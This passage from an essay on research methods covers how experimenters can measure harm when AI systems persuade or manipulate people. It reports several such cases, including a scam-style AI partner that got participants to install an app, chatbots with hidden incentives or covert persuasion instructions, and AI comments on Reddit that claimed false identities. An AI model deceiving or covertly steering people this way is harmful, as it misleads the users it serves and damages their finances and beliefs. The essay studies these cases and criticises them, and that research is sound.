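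Beneficence limits the size of the loss. If researchers can show with a £1 bonus that an AI can steer people toward the worse of two funds, they can't justify risking £100 unless they would learn something important from using the larger sum. Justice affects whom they recruit. Fraudsters look for people who are lonely, in debt or losing their memory, and a researcher who recruits the same people for the same reason needs a strong justification.

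US regulations turn these principles into tests. Risk is minimal if the likely harm or discomfort is no greater than people ordinarily encounter in daily life or in routine examinations. Much depends on this definition, because a board can waive or alter informed consent only for minimal-risk research. Sen, Hébert-Dufresne and colleagues (2025), in *Ethical Frameworks for Conducting Social Challenge Studies*, list the conditions in the 2009 version of the rules:

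- The research involves no more than minimal risk.
- The waiver won't adversely affect participants' rights and welfare.
- Researchers couldn't practicably do the study without it.
- Where appropriate, they give participants the missing information afterwards.

A later revision added a condition about identifiable data.

When comparing a fraud study with daily life, it makes more sense to use the risks that people accept as part of an ordinary, reasonably safe life, such as an annoying sales call, than every risk they face. Criminals phone older people every day, so if crime counted, a researcher could argue that a simulated scam exposes them to nothing unusual. That reasoning would let researchers do more to people as crime increased.

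The American Psychological Association's ethics code also prohibits psychologists from deceiving participants about research that is reasonably expected to cause physical pain or severe emotional distress. Psychologists must explain any deception by the end of data collection and let participants withdraw their data.

Companies that test their own models often fall outside the federal rules, which mainly cover research that government agencies conduct or fund. An internal board reviewed Google DeepMind's manipulation study, and Akbulut and colleagues say that independent academics chair the board.

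### Invented scenarios, invented products and bonuses

The safest way to stage a loss is to make it imaginary. In *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), participants talked about a fictional everyday situation with an AI that had a hidden incentive. The consent form told them that the researchers would withhold some details until the end. The researchers later revealed the incentive, asked how strongly participants agreed that it was morally wrong, and then debriefed them fully. Asking at that point is an easy way to learn what people think of the influence itself. But participants were judging a trick that had caused them no real loss, and like the people who chose for an invented user in Sabour and colleagues' study, they had little reason to resist bad advice.

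People probably take more care when they think a product is real. The dark-pattern experiment with the identity-theft plan relied on this, as did Google DeepMind's study with invented funds. Participants can't lose money on a product that doesn't exist, but if they believe in it, they choose as if they could. But they never use the product, so researchers can't find out whether it would have served them well. Researchers also have to tell participants the truth quickly, because someone who thinks she has just signed up for identity-theft protection might cancel the protection she already pays for.

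If only a bonus is at stake, participants can lose real money and still receive their promised pay. This protects them only if the promised pay is fair by itself. If a study pays £3 for an hour's work and people count on a £5 bonus to make it worthwhile, an AI that causes someone to lose the bonus has in effect cut her wages. People often gamble more freely with money they have just received than with their savings, which economists call the house-money effect. An experiment with bonuses may therefore overstate how easily an AI could get someone to risk her own money.

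### Giving the money back

Researchers can remove even the loss of a bonus by paying everyone the full amount at the end. The first choice is still informative if participants believed that it would affect their pay. If they expect a refund, they have less at stake than the researchers think:

perceived stake = money at risk × (1 − believed chance of a refund)

If a participant has £2 at risk but thinks there is a 50% chance she will get it back whatever she chooses, she will act as if only £1 were at stake. If she thinks the chance is 90%, she will act as if 20p were at stake, and may follow the chatbot's advice just to finish sooner. Researchers can check for this by asking what she expected to happen to the money, as long as they ask before announcing the refund.

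Researchers should also wait to announce the refund until participants have made any informed second choice, so that the money is still at risk when they choose. The researchers then record what each choice would have paid and give everyone the full bonus. If they announce the refund first, participants lose nothing by giving up the worse fund or by stubbornly keeping it.

Refunds are hard to keep secret from people who take part in many online studies and discuss them with each other. Many experimental economists refuse to deceive participants, because an experiment with payoffs stops working once people doubt that the payoffs are real. Researchers could avoid an outright lie by promising that participants will receive "at least" what their choices earn, though some will guess from the phrase that their losses will be refunded.

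### A harmless action in place of a harmful one

None of these devices helps much in studying a crime in which the victim sends her savings to a stranger. Researchers can instead ask participants to do something that resembles the harmful act but does no damage.

In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) simulated romance-baiting, a scam in which criminals spend weeks befriending or courting someone online before steering them into a fake investment. For seven days, participants exchanged WhatsApp messages with two partners, spending at least 15 minutes a day on each. They thought both were people, but one was an AI agent built mainly on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Both partners followed an agenda drawn from real scammers' playbooks and, on the last day, asked the participant to install a harmless app. Of the 22 people who finished, 46% installed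 it when the AI asked and 18% when the human asked.

That is about ten people compared with four, and the requests differed. The human recommended a puzzle app and the AI a productivity app, each with a different pretext, so some of the gap may reflect which app people wanted. Participants had also agreed to spend a week talking to these partners for a study, and may have seen the request as part of it. But they also trusted the AI significantly more, and most sent it 70–80% of their messages.

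Even with a perfectly matched pair of apps, the experiment wouldn't have shown that the AI could harm anyone, because people often install free apps on friends' recommendations, and doing so is usually reasonable. Gressel and colleagues accept this, writing that the compliance rates reflect "functional trust rather than predicted financial loss".

The study wasn't entirely harmless either. The researchers reported no adverse events, but after learning the truth one participant wrote, "I can't believe my new friend wasn't real." The ethics board approved the deception partly because it judged the risks to be no greater than those of everyday online messaging, where people can't be sure who they are talking to. That comparison seems generous, since most people who message us aren't following a fraudster's manual. The researchers did screen out people in severe distress, ban links and calls,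 monitor the chats for signs of trouble, and stop after a week to limit emotional attachment.

*Vulnerability of Older Adults to Government Impersonation Scams* (Yu, Mottola and colleagues, 2023) used a substitute much closer to the real danger. Researchers at Rush University invented a government agency, the US Retirement Protection Task Force, and warned 644 older adults by letter, email and phone of unusual activity on their benefits files. Human callers asked for personal information, including the last four digits of the person's Social Security number.

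About two-thirds of the participants neither answered nor called back. Another 15% spoke to the agent but were suspicious, and the researchers classed the remaining 16.4% as taken in, including anyone who engaged without scepticism but disclosed nothing. By a stricter measure, 12% shared personal information and nearly 5% gave the digits. The study didn't need a control group to show that the calls caused these disclosures, because participants couldn't have given the agency their details if it had never contacted them.

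Giving part of a Social Security number to an unknown caller is a bad idea whatever a person's preferences, and it was safe in the Rush experiment only because of who was calling. That experiment therefore measured how many people made a dangerous choice, though not how much harm the choice would otherwise have caused them. In the romance experiment, the partner asked participants to install a puzzle app, which would be an ordinary thing to do whoever suggested it, so the result shows only how many people did what their partner asked.

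The Rush participants had much weaker protection. They averaged 85 years old, and 82 of them had dementia. All had joined a long-running study of ageing and agreed to annual clinical assessments, but the researchers sought no further consent for the fake scam because it depended on deception. The researchers planned to follow the calls with a discussion and a talk on fraud, but the pandemic disrupted this, and the debriefing was still under way when the paper came out nearly two years after the calls. Some participants may have spent much of that time worrying about their benefits. The board had a fair case for allowing the deception, since asking people to consent to a fake scam call would have ruined the test, but it could have required a debriefing by phone within days.

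Other researchers have asked for some consent first. In *Phishing vulnerability compounded by older age, apolipoprotein E e4 genotype*, a University of Florida team sent simulated phishing emails to people who had agreed to take part in a study of how well they "understand themselves and others". These participants knew that they would receive questionnaires by email, but not that some of the other emails would be fake. That is more respectful than telling them nothing, though few people would guess from the description that the study tested whether they fall for scams.

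### Warning, screening and correcting

Researchers can be more candid by asking people to agree in advance to some unspecified deception. Participants don't learn what the deception is, but they can decline to join the study. A vague warning may still put them on guard. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, told 3,160 people that they might encounter persuasive information, then gave some of them a chatbot that quietly argued against their views on a universal basic income. The researchers list the warning among the reasons their small effect might understate what a determined company could achieve. Future studies could randomly vary the wording of the consent form to test whether a more explicit warning makes the AI less persuasive.

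Researchers can also screen out people whom the study might hurt badly. Sen and colleagues recommend asking what about the particular study could make someone vulnerable. An age limit of 75 would exclude a retired accountant of 80, who may be perfectly safe in an experiment on fund fees. It would also admit a man of 30 whose wife has just left him, who should probably not spend a week bonding with a fake friend. But screening also removes some of the people whom a real persuader would target.

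Debriefing is the only protection that can undo a false belief, and people who need it may not realize it. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which AI models talked participants into conspiracy theories they had been unsure about. Those participants rated the AI as more informative than participants it had talked out of such theories did. Corrections afterwards reversed the change in belief.

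A correction won't always work this well, so researchers should test it. Akbulut and colleagues ended their experiments with a video, written information and a compulsory comprehension quiz. That is better than a page of text that participants can skip, but someone can pass a quiz on what the researchers said and still believe the chatbot. Asking about the belief again is a more direct check. Suppose the control group rates its belief in a false claim at 30 out of 100, the misled group rates its belief at 45, and the debriefing lowers that to 33. A fifth of the effect remains, so the researchers need to correct it further.

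Researchers may need to check again later, because changes in attitude can last. In a side experiment, Velez and colleagues had a chatbot present social media favourably, and about 60% of the effect on people's attitudes remained three weeks later. Sen and colleagues describe an experiment in which merely answering survey questions about conspiracy theories increased belief in them by 3%, mainly when people could only agree or disagree.

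An effective debriefing also ends the harm that some researchers want to track. If a team wants to know whether an AI's career advice leaves people less happy after six months, it can't correct the advice on the first day. But if the team has reason to think the advice is bad, it shouldn't wait six months to correct it. Well-being over time is therefore a practical standard in studies of ordinary AI advice or companionship, which researchers don't expect to be harmful, but it is seldom practical in studies of deliberate manipulation.

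The other standards depend on which device the researchers use:

| Device | Revealed preference | Reflective endorsement | Objective welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented scenario | No, because nobody gives anything up | Opinions of the AI's conduct only | Only for the person in the story |
| Fictitious product | Yes, if participants think it is real | Of the choice, but not of living with the product | Only if its stated terms are clearly worse |
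| Bonus | Yes, for small windfalls | Yes | Yes, in money |
| Refund | Yes, if unexpected | Yes, if the re-choice comes first | Yes, as the loss before the refund |
| Harmless action | Shows what people agree to do | Yes, by asking if they regret agreeing | Only if the act would normally be unwise |

### The r/changemyview experiment

In November 2024, researchers from the University of Zurich began posting AI-written comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and invite others to argue against it. They didn't tell the users, the moderators or Reddit. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) is an independent analysis of the comments, which the moderators later released. Over four months, 34 accounts posted more than 1,500 of them. For some, a language model first guessed the user's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from old posts so that the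 AI could tailor its argument. In 43% of the comments, the AI claimed a personal identity or experience. According to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), its claimed identities included a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter.

The researchers told the moderators about the experiment in March 2025, after finishing it, and the moderators told the users on 26 April. The moderators objected that the team had manipulated people without asking them and broken rules against AI comments and impersonation. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called the experiment "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen". Sarah Gilbert of Cornell University argued that it had also harmed the forum, because users who suspect they are arguing with bots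 may stop taking part in good faith.

The researchers replied that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the forum's rules, and that disclosing the AI would have made the study unfeasible. They also said that they had checked every comment for harmful content, and that the users had asked for arguments against their views. This last point has some force, because someone who posts on r/changemyview wants strangers to try to persuade her, unlike an 85-year-old answering the phone. But she hasn't agreed to hear from an invented rape victim. Checking the comments for harmful content also doesn't address the main complaint, since a fabricated life story can support a reasonable conclusion and still deceive the reader about why she should believe it.

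The claim that there was no alternative is even weaker. The moderators pointed out that OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the forum's posts, without experimenting on users who hadn't consented. They also said they were happy to help researchers who approached them first. They might well have refused this study, but expecting a refusal doesn't make it impracticable to ask. Velez and colleagues later built their own chatbot service, recruited users who agreed to take part in a study, and studied covert persuasion on them over eight weeks.

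The university at first defended the project, telling the moderators that the risks were minimal and that suppressing the findings would be disproportionate. It gave the lead researcher a formal warning. According to an article in the AI Incident Database, a spokesperson said the ethics board had advised the team to follow the forum's rules and would adopt a stricter review process. 404 Media reported in *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* that Reddit had removed the accounts and was considering legal action, and that the university said the results would not be published. According to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*, the researchers apologised and permanently stopped using the data.

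The results were not published, and they would have provided little evidence about harm. The researchers measured success by the "delta", a mark that users give to comments that changed their view. A delta shows that someone found an argument convincing, so it is evidence of efficacy. The researchers didn't ask users whether they stood by their new opinions after learning who had written the comments, and most topics had no answer that was plainly better for the user. The team went without users' consent to make the experiment realistic, but the realism didn't help them observe a loss under any of the standards.

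Sen and colleagues use the case to argue for clearer rules on what they call social challenge studies, which they compare to medical trials that deliberately infect healthy volunteers. Doctors in those trials use the lowest dose that will answer the question. Persuasion researchers could likewise limit how often, how intensely and for how long they expose people to false or manipulative messages. If researchers can't get each person's consent, Sen and colleagues say, they should seek approval from the community, for example through its moderators, and show an oversight board that no less harmful method would work. The analogy is imperfect because doctors can isolate an infected volunteer, but a forum comment may reach people who never enrolled.

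### Questions for a reviewer

Someone reviewing a protocol for this kind of experiment could ask:

- By which standard will the researchers say that a participant chose badly, and will the protective devices leave them able to measure it?
- Could a participant end up worse off than if she had never taken part, counting distress and false beliefs as well as money?
- If the researchers want to hide something, would knowing it spoil the result, or would it mainly lead people to refuse?
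- What will participants think happens to their money, and how will the researchers find out?
- If the study uses a harmless action, would the same action be dangerous if a criminal had asked for it?
- Who might this particular study hurt badly, and what would make the researchers stop early?
- By what date will every participant know the truth, and how will the researchers check that the false beliefs have gone?

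## Scoring one experiment under every standard

This invented experiment uses round numbers to make the arithmetic easy to check. Researchers ask 2,000 people to choose between two bonds and promise them whatever their chosen bond pays. Bond A pays £3.00, and Bond B pays £2.40 and carries an "ethical" label. Everyone sees these terms. A random half then talk with an AI that has hidden instructions to argue for B, while the control group reads a neutral description of both bonds. Below, "the persuaded group" means all 1,000 people who talk with the AI, including the many it fails to persuade.

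Before any of this, the researchers ask all 2,000 participants what they want from an investment. In each group, 700 people say their only goal is to make the most money.

### Movement and money

In the control group 20% choose B, and in the persuaded group 50% do, so the AI moved choices by 30 percentage points. A different sample of people would give a slightly different figure. Penn State's *Confidence Intervals*, a page of teaching notes, gives the usual formula for the uncertainty, where p is the share of a group choosing B and n is the size of the group:

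95% interval = (p₁ − p₂) ± 1.96 × √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂]

Here that is 0.30 ± 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5/1,000 + 0.2 × 0.8/1,000), or 30 points give or take 4.

This is a net figure, since the AI may have turned a few people away from B while persuading others to choose it. Sabour and colleagues could count shifts in both directions because their participants rated the options before and after talking to the AI. Their helpful AI shifted 31.7% of purchase decisions to the best option and 28.3% to a harmful one, and a net figure would have hidden most of these shifts.

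The persuaded group earns £2.70 on average and the control group £2.88. The 18p difference is the 30-point shift multiplied by the 60p gap between the bonds, and its interval runs from about 16p to 20p. The 18p is an average across the persuaded group, in which the people whom the AI moved to B lose 60p each and the others lose nothing.

Movement translates into lost money here because B pays everybody less. In *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026), whether movement harmed shoppers depended on their preferences. The experiment used simulated shoppers with fixed preferences, so the researchers knew which product was best for each. When a shopping agent asked questions slanted toward a sponsored product, that product's share of 40 cases rose from 40% to 70%, also 30 points. All 12 cases that changed were worse for the shopper. In the 16 cases where the sponsored product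 was already the best one, the slanted questions did no harm. Real participants don't have fixed preferences that researchers can look up, so the researchers in the bond experiment asked about goals.

### Stated goals

In each group, 700 people said they wanted only the most money. Of these, 70 controls and 280 persuaded participants chose B. The difference is 210 people, or 21% of the whole group, so 21 of the 30 points come from choices that contradict what people had said they wanted. The other 9 points come from the remaining 300 people in each group, of whom 130 controls and 220 persuaded participants chose B.

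The goals the 700 reported gave them no reason to want B. A tenth of them chose it even without the AI, perhaps because they misread the terms or answered the question about goals carelessly. A researcher without a control group would blame the AI for all 280.

The AI also moved both kinds of investor by 30 percentage points, from 10% to 40% among those who wanted only money and from 43% to 73% among the rest. An adviser helping people find the bond that suited them should have moved the second group more. The equal shift suggests that the AI did little to tailor its advice to what each investor wanted, though it doesn't prove bad intent.

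### Before and after the debriefing

Next, the researchers let everyone switch bonds for free, before revealing anything. Of the 500 persuaded participants who chose B, 10 switched to A. Unlike the bookshop's offer of a dollar, this test compares B with A, the bond they gave up to get it. But the other 98% kept B while still believing whatever the AI had told them.

The researchers then disclose the AI's instructions, repeat both payouts, explain what the label covers, and ask everyone to choose again. The share choosing B falls from 50% to 38% in the persuaded group and from 20% to 19% in the control group. The control group's 1-point drop roughly indicates how many people would have changed their minds anyway. Subtracting it from the persuaded group's 12-point drop leaves 11 points, the share of the persuaded group who disowned their choice of B once they knew what had happened.

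The formula above doesn't suit this step because the same people choose twice. Researchers need to know how many switched in each direction, which Salvi and colleagues reported for their book buyers. Suppose 130 persuaded participants switched away from B and 10 switched to it, while 20 controls switched away and 10 switched to it. The interval around the 11 points is then about 9 to 13.

| Score | Result | What it supports | What it leaves open |
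|---|---|---|---|
| Movement | 30 points (26 to 34) | The AI changed what people chose | Whether the change was bad for them |
| Money | 18p per person (16p to 20p) | The AI reduced what people earned | Whether the label was worth the money to them |
| Stated goals | 21 points (18 to 24) | The AI led people to choose against goals they had stated | Whether they found a good reason to change their goals |
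| Free switch | 2% of those who chose B | Hardly anyone wanted to undo the choice at the time | Whether they would want to once informed |
| Informed re-choice | 11 points (9 to 13) | Some people gave up B when they learned the facts | Whether they were rejecting the bond or the AI |

The money score counts a loss for everyone the AI moved, including people who had said that other things mattered to them. The stated-goals score leaves those people out, and the re-choice score leaves out anyone who stands by B. The stated-goals and re-choice scores also count different people. Even if everyone who disowned B had wanted only money, about 10 of the 21 points would remain. These are people who said that only money mattered, took less of it, and stuck with that after learning why. The AI may have given them a good reason to care about ethical investment, or the debriefing may have failed to undo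 its influence, and we can't tell which from their choices.

*Revealed-preference analysis with framing effects* develops ways to infer preferences from people who choose the same thing however the options are presented. In the persuaded group, 370 people chose B both times and 490 chose A both times. But all 860 had talked with the AI before their first choice, so their consistency may only mean that its influence lasted.

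### What would change the verdict

Suppose every participant values investing ethically at £1, did so before the experiment, and the label is accurate. Then B is worth £3.40 to each of them. The AI has moved 30 people in 100 to the better bond and made the average participant 12p better off, although the money score shows a loss of 18p. Nobody would have said beforehand that only money mattered, so the stated-goals score would be zero. The 80% of controls who chose A would be the ones making a mistake, possibly because they skimmed past the label.

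In general, if the label is worth the same amount to everyone:

average loss = 0.30 × (60p − value of the label)

If the label is worth 25p to people, the average loss is 10.5p, and if it is worth 60p, there is no average loss. The value used must be what the label was worth to them before the conversation, because the AI may have raised that value. A false label has a value of zero, however much people would pay for a true one, because they didn't get what they gave up the money for.

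Resentment would affect only the last row of the table. Suppose the researchers also debrief people whom the AI encouraged to pick a bond they already wanted, and conclude that resentment explains 5 of the 11 points. That leaves 6 points, with an interval of roughly 4 to 8 or wider. If they had decided beforehand to report harm only when it clearly exceeds 5 points, the result would no longer qualify after this correction. The money and stated-goals scores would stay the same because the researchers recorded them before anyone had a reason to be resentful.

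### The order of measurement

A single group of participants can supply all of these scores if the researchers collect them in this order:

1. Ask about goals.
2. Hold the conversation and record the choice.
3. Offer a free switch.
4. Debrief.
5. Offer the choice again, with the money still at stake, and then restore the lost 60p.
6. Follow up some weeks later, asking about regret and checking for false beliefs.

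Each step can influence only the steps after it. If the researchers asked about goals after the conversation, the AI might already have changed the answers. Suppose it had talked 150 of the 280 money-minded people who chose B into saying that ethics mattered to them too. Only 130 would then appear to contradict their goals, compared with 70 controls, and the score would drop from 21 points to 6. *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, a 2026 experiment on pension portfolios, guarded against a similar problem. After people had revised their portfolios, its researchers asked which information they had relied on, and used the answers only for description, never as controls in the analysis.

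Asking people about their goals first also has a drawback, because a question about money may make them think harder about money. The size of this problem is uncertain. *Repeated measure designs in survey experiments* describes influential research that largely dismissed such worries, but notes that it relied on six experiments, all with convenience samples of fairly practised survey-takers. The bond researchers could ask about goals a few days earlier, among other questions, and skip the question for a random tenth of each group. If that tenth chooses B about as often as the rest, the question probably had little effect.

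Experimenters should ask the advised group and the control group the same questions. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), people decided how much of a £97 lottery prize they would give to charity if they won. Participants assigned to receive advice first stated a provisional preference, while the controls went straight to their final decision. The paper reports that neither AI nor human advice changed how much people gave. That may well be right, but people who have just named a figure may be more likely to stick to it, which could have hidden an effect of the advice.

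Experimenters have to offer the free switch before giving participants any hint of manipulation, including a survey question about whether the AI seemed biased. That question is worth asking later, but it can't replace a measure of loss. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) points out that users may follow an AI's advice even when they recognise that the AI is manipulative, or keep to their own judgement without noticing the manipulation.

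Participants also need to think that each choice is their last. Salvi and colleagues based the bonus on the choice people made after the debriefing. If the bond participants knew they would get to choose again, they could pick B to humour the AI and switch later without losing any of the bonus, so their first choice would show very little about whether the AI had persuaded them. The follow-up comes after the debriefing, so it measures only the AI influence that remains after the researchers' correction.

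### What to fix in advance

Researchers with five scores can nearly always find one that supports the conclusion they wanted. Even if an AI did no harm, a team that ran five independent tests, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, would have about a 23% chance of getting at least one. The real figure would be lower because scores from the same participants overlap. To limit this problem in medical trials, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommends that companies specify all outcomes, time points, patient groups and analyses beforehand. For the bond experiment, four decisions matter most.

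The first is the main standard. A developer looking for danger might choose stated goals, because that standard still counts people whom the AI persuaded so thoroughly that they stand by B. Someone accusing a company of harming its customers might want a stricter test that combines two standards. The FDA's *Guidance Recap Podcast* describes such a test in trials of cell transplants for diabetes, where a patient counts as a success only if a blood-sugar measure returns to normal and episodes of low blood sugar also stop. Here, the researchers could count a participant as harmed only if she said her only goal was to get the most money, chose B, and gave it up after the debriefing. If 100 persuaded participants and 10 controls meet all three conditions, the score is 9 points, with an interval of 7 to 11.

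The researchers should also state which direction of persuasion counts as harmful, and for whom. Here it is persuasion toward B, for people who want only money. If they add a group in which the AI argues for A, they should analyse it separately so that its gains don't hide the losses from persuasion toward B. Schoenegger and colleagues, who ran the quiz experiment with Claude and paid human persuaders, registered separate questions for persuasion toward right and wrong answers.

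Then they need to set the smallest loss that counts, because with enough participants even a loss of a tenth of a penny would be statistically significant. Riesthuis and Cribbie (2025), in *When are scientific findings deemed practically or theoretically relevant?*, explain how to claim a meaningful effect only if the whole interval lies beyond a threshold. If the threshold is an average loss of 12p, the bond experiment meets it, since its interval starts at about 16p. With 100 people per group instead of 1,000, the same 18p loss would have an interval of roughly 10p to 26p, which excludes zero but includes losses below the threshold. The researchers therefore have to choose their sample size with the threshold in mind. Salvi and colleagues chose theirs to detect a 10-point change in which books people picked, which is a sensible target for measuring steering but wasn't designed for measuring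 loss.

Justifying a threshold is harder than applying it. Riesthuis and Cribbie cite a review of 122 studies that tested whether an effect was too small to matter. Only 23 of them gave any reason for their threshold. *What to make of equivalence testing with a post-specified margin?* (2018) explains that a finding of "no meaningful effect" is worthless if the threshold is too generous, but hardly any study can reach that finding if the threshold is too strict. One defensible approach would be to measure a sales method that regulators already tolerate and use the result as a baseline. If a bank's ordinary web page leads 5 customers in 100 to buy a bond they later disown, researchers could test whether the AI's rate is clearly higher.

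Finally, the decision rule sets what the researchers will conclude from each possible result. Salvi and colleagues predicted that people would be no less likely to keep their book after the persuasive chat than after the neutral one. They counted this as supported because the estimate was in the predicted direction and its interval included zero. But an interval that includes zero may also include a sizeable loss. Their interval extended down only to −1.8 points, so they could have reached the same conclusion with a better rule, one that required the interval to exclude any loss greater than 2 points.

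For the stricter test, the bond researchers could set a threshold of 5 points before seeing the results. They would report harm if the whole interval is above 5, report that any harm was too small to count if the whole interval is below 5, and otherwise call the result inconclusive. Their interval of 7 to 11 would then count as harm. If they chose the threshold after seeing the interval, they could pick 5 and report harm, or pick 12 and report that any harm was too small to count.

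## How far small staged losses reveal serious danger

The bond experiment showed harm by its own rule, but nobody in it could lose more than 60p, and the researchers paid that back. Developers and regulators worry about an AI that could talk people out of their savings, encourage them to hurt themselves or sway an election. Evaluators who draw conclusions about those dangers from a lost bonus have to assume that the AI would be about as persuasive with far more at stake, with people who weren't in the sample, and outside a study. They often also assume that its influence would build up over many conversations. Any of these assumptions could be wrong, and some errors would lead evaluators to overestimate the danger while others would lead them to underestimate it.

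### Do people resist more when they have more to lose?

People presumably think harder before giving up £60,000 than 60p. *Cognitive Biases* (Enke, Gneezy and colleagues, 2023) tested whether thinking harder helps, though nobody tried to persuade the participants. In the study, 1,236 students in Nairobi worked on problems that people often get wrong, for a maximum bonus of either $1.30 or $130. The larger sum was more than a typical participant's monthly income. In one problem, 1% of women have breast cancer, and a scan detects 80% of cancers but gives a false alarm for 9.6% of healthy women. A woman with a positive scan has about an 8% chance of having cancer, but most people guess much higher.

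Students playing for the larger bonus took about 40% longer, but in five of the six tasks they did not make significantly fewer errors. The exception was a test whose questions have a tempting wrong answer, where students did somewhat better when they slowed down. Even with a month's income at stake, error rates ranged from 40% to 90%.

Higher stakes often have a large effect on behaviour in other kinds of task. Enke and colleagues cite experiments on preferences and on games between players, including a bargaining game in which people act more selfishly when the sums are large.

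The effect of raising the stakes probably depends on why the persuasion works. A participant who picks the worse of two bonds to be agreeable would presumably stop if it cost her £600. Someone who doesn't understand how their fees compare could make the same mistake with her life savings, because a larger sum doesn't make the fees clearer. Outside the laboratory, though, the larger sum does give her a reason to ask her sister or an accountant, which the students in Nairobi couldn't do.

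Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, studied stakes and bad AI advice together by asking people about obscure film details, chosen so that the AI would be wrong. In one experiment, with 843 people, some participants gained 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and could say "I don't know" for free. With money at stake, people consulted the AI on about 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3, and the share they answered correctly rose from 11% to 16%. People without the AI got about 28% right. The money made people a little more careful, but most of the loss in accuracy remained. This AI supplied answers without arguing for them, and 10 cents is too little for us to infer much about how people would behave with £10,000 at stake.

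Fraud records do cover large sums. Money Talks News' *Scam Losses Topped $3 Billion for Americans 60 and Older* (2026) reports that most losses among people 60 and older are under $1,000. But Inland News Today's *Reported fraud losses among older Americans hit $3 billion in 2025* (2026) cites the FTC's finding that 6% of older victims lost $100,000 or more and accounted for 70% of the total amount lost. These 6,769 people lost an average of about $310,000 each.

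High stakes don't protect everyone, but we can't tell how much they help because nobody knows how many people refused when a criminal asked for $100,000. The size of a loss also depends on how much the victim has. Novak (2026), in *New Data Show How Much Worse Scams Are Getting*, points out that we should expect older Americans to report the largest individual losses because they hold so much of the country's wealth.

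### The people a study leaves out

Ethical screening excludes people whom a study might hurt badly, and these people may suffer most of the harm in real life. If an AI scam reaches 1,000 people, for example, most of the harm may fall on 50 who are at high risk, such as those who are recently bereaved or deep in debt. A study that screened out such people would not measure that harm.

| | People | Persuaded to pay | Loss for each person who pays | Total loss |
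|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most people | 950 | 19 (2%) | £200 | £3,800 |
| High-risk people | 50 | 20 (40%) | £10,000 | £200,000 |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 39 (3.9%) | | £203,800 |

A study that screens out all 50 would find that the AI persuades 2% of people, about half the true figure. If it could measure real losses, it would put the average at £4 per person instead of £204. Recruiting more participants with the same screening would only make the 2% estimate more precise.

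The bias is this large only if some people are far more vulnerable than others. In ordinary quiz conversations, the differences seem modest. Jones and colleagues gave participants a questionnaire designed to measure how easily people are persuaded. Across three pooled experiments, the AI's success rate was 3.9 percentage points higher for each standard deviation increase in score. If scores follow a bell curve, excluding the most persuadable tenth would lower the average success rate by less than one point. Expertise in the subject didn't make people more resistant, so a sample with too many experts might not distort the result much either. But an AI discussing a physics quiz isn't exploiting grief or debt, which may matter far more than a general tendency to be persuaded.

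Researchers can also be wrong about who is vulnerable. The Active Age's *Scams against older adults have quadrupled since 2020* reports the FTC's finding that older adults report losing money to fraud less often than younger adults, but lose more when it happens. The agency suggests that older adults may be better at avoiding fraud, or more inclined to report failed attempts. An upper age limit for participants could therefore exclude people who are harder to fool but lose more when they are fooled.

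People who choose to join a persuasion study may also be unusual. Hackenburg and colleagues caution that people who wouldn't opt into such conversations may respond differently, and it is hard to guess whether they would be easier or harder to persuade.

### Guarded and trusting participants

Participants who have agreed to possible deception may be more guarded than they would be at home, which would lead a study to understate the danger. But the evidence so far suggests that a warning gives people only limited protection. In the bookshop experiment, Salvi and colleagues warned one group, and this only slightly reduced how many people chose a sponsored book.

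*Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), a study of personalised AI advice, offers the possible explanation that people can know an argument has been tailored to them, or that the AI may be biased, and still lack the knowledge to contest it. A man who suspects that a chatbot is selling him something may not know enough about identity theft to see what is wrong with the pitch.

Participants may also be too trusting. Someone who would never install an app for a stranger might do it in a university study, assuming that an ethics board has checked that the app is safe. The Rush University experiment, which used a fake government agency, avoided both problems because the people who were phoned did not know the calls were part of a study. Researchers could run a similar test with an AI caller, but it would raise the same objections about consent.

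### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

A single session might understate the danger of an AI that people talk to every day. Velez and colleagues tested this in their study of covert persuasion. After participants had used a chatbot for about four weeks, some spent the next eight weeks with a version that quietly argued against their view of a universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone. It could raise the subject at most once per conversation, in a sentence or two, and only where it fitted naturally. Others used an ordinary version, and some of these then had one conversation with an AI that openly argued against their view.

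| | Shift in overall attitude | Shift in support for $1,500 a month |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of covert persuasion | 0.034 SD | 1 point (−1.6 to 3.7) |
| One open conversation | 0.36 SD | 21 points (17 to 25) |

Part of the explanation is that the covert chatbot rarely had an opportunity. It raised the policy in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of its users never encountered the subject, even though the researchers added a news story and suggested topics to create more openings. When the policy did come up, the sentences naming it totaled a median of 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

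The rarity of the chatbot's arguments doesn't fully explain why the measured effect was small. Adjusting for the people who never heard them raises the estimate to only 0.068 SD. The third of users whose earlier conversations had offered the most openings for these arguments heard them more than twice as often as the bottom third, but were no more persuaded. Weekly surveys also showed no clear sign of the effect growing.

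The influence may have faded between mentions. The estimated effect was larger among people who had an opening for the subject within a day of the final survey (0.099 SD) than among those who had one within a week (0.059 SD). Which group people fell into depended on what they chose to talk about, so the comparison is only suggestive. Hackenburg and colleagues found more direct evidence of fading: when they surveyed people again five to ten months after a single conversation about politics, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

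If each exposure adds the same amount and a fixed share of the total fades before the next one, there is a limit to how much influence can build up:

maximum effect = effect of one exposure ÷ share that fades before the next

Suppose each exposure moves someone by 2 points. If half the effect fades before the next exposure, the total never gets above 4 points. If exposures come ten times as often, only about 7% fades in between, and the total can reach nearly 30.

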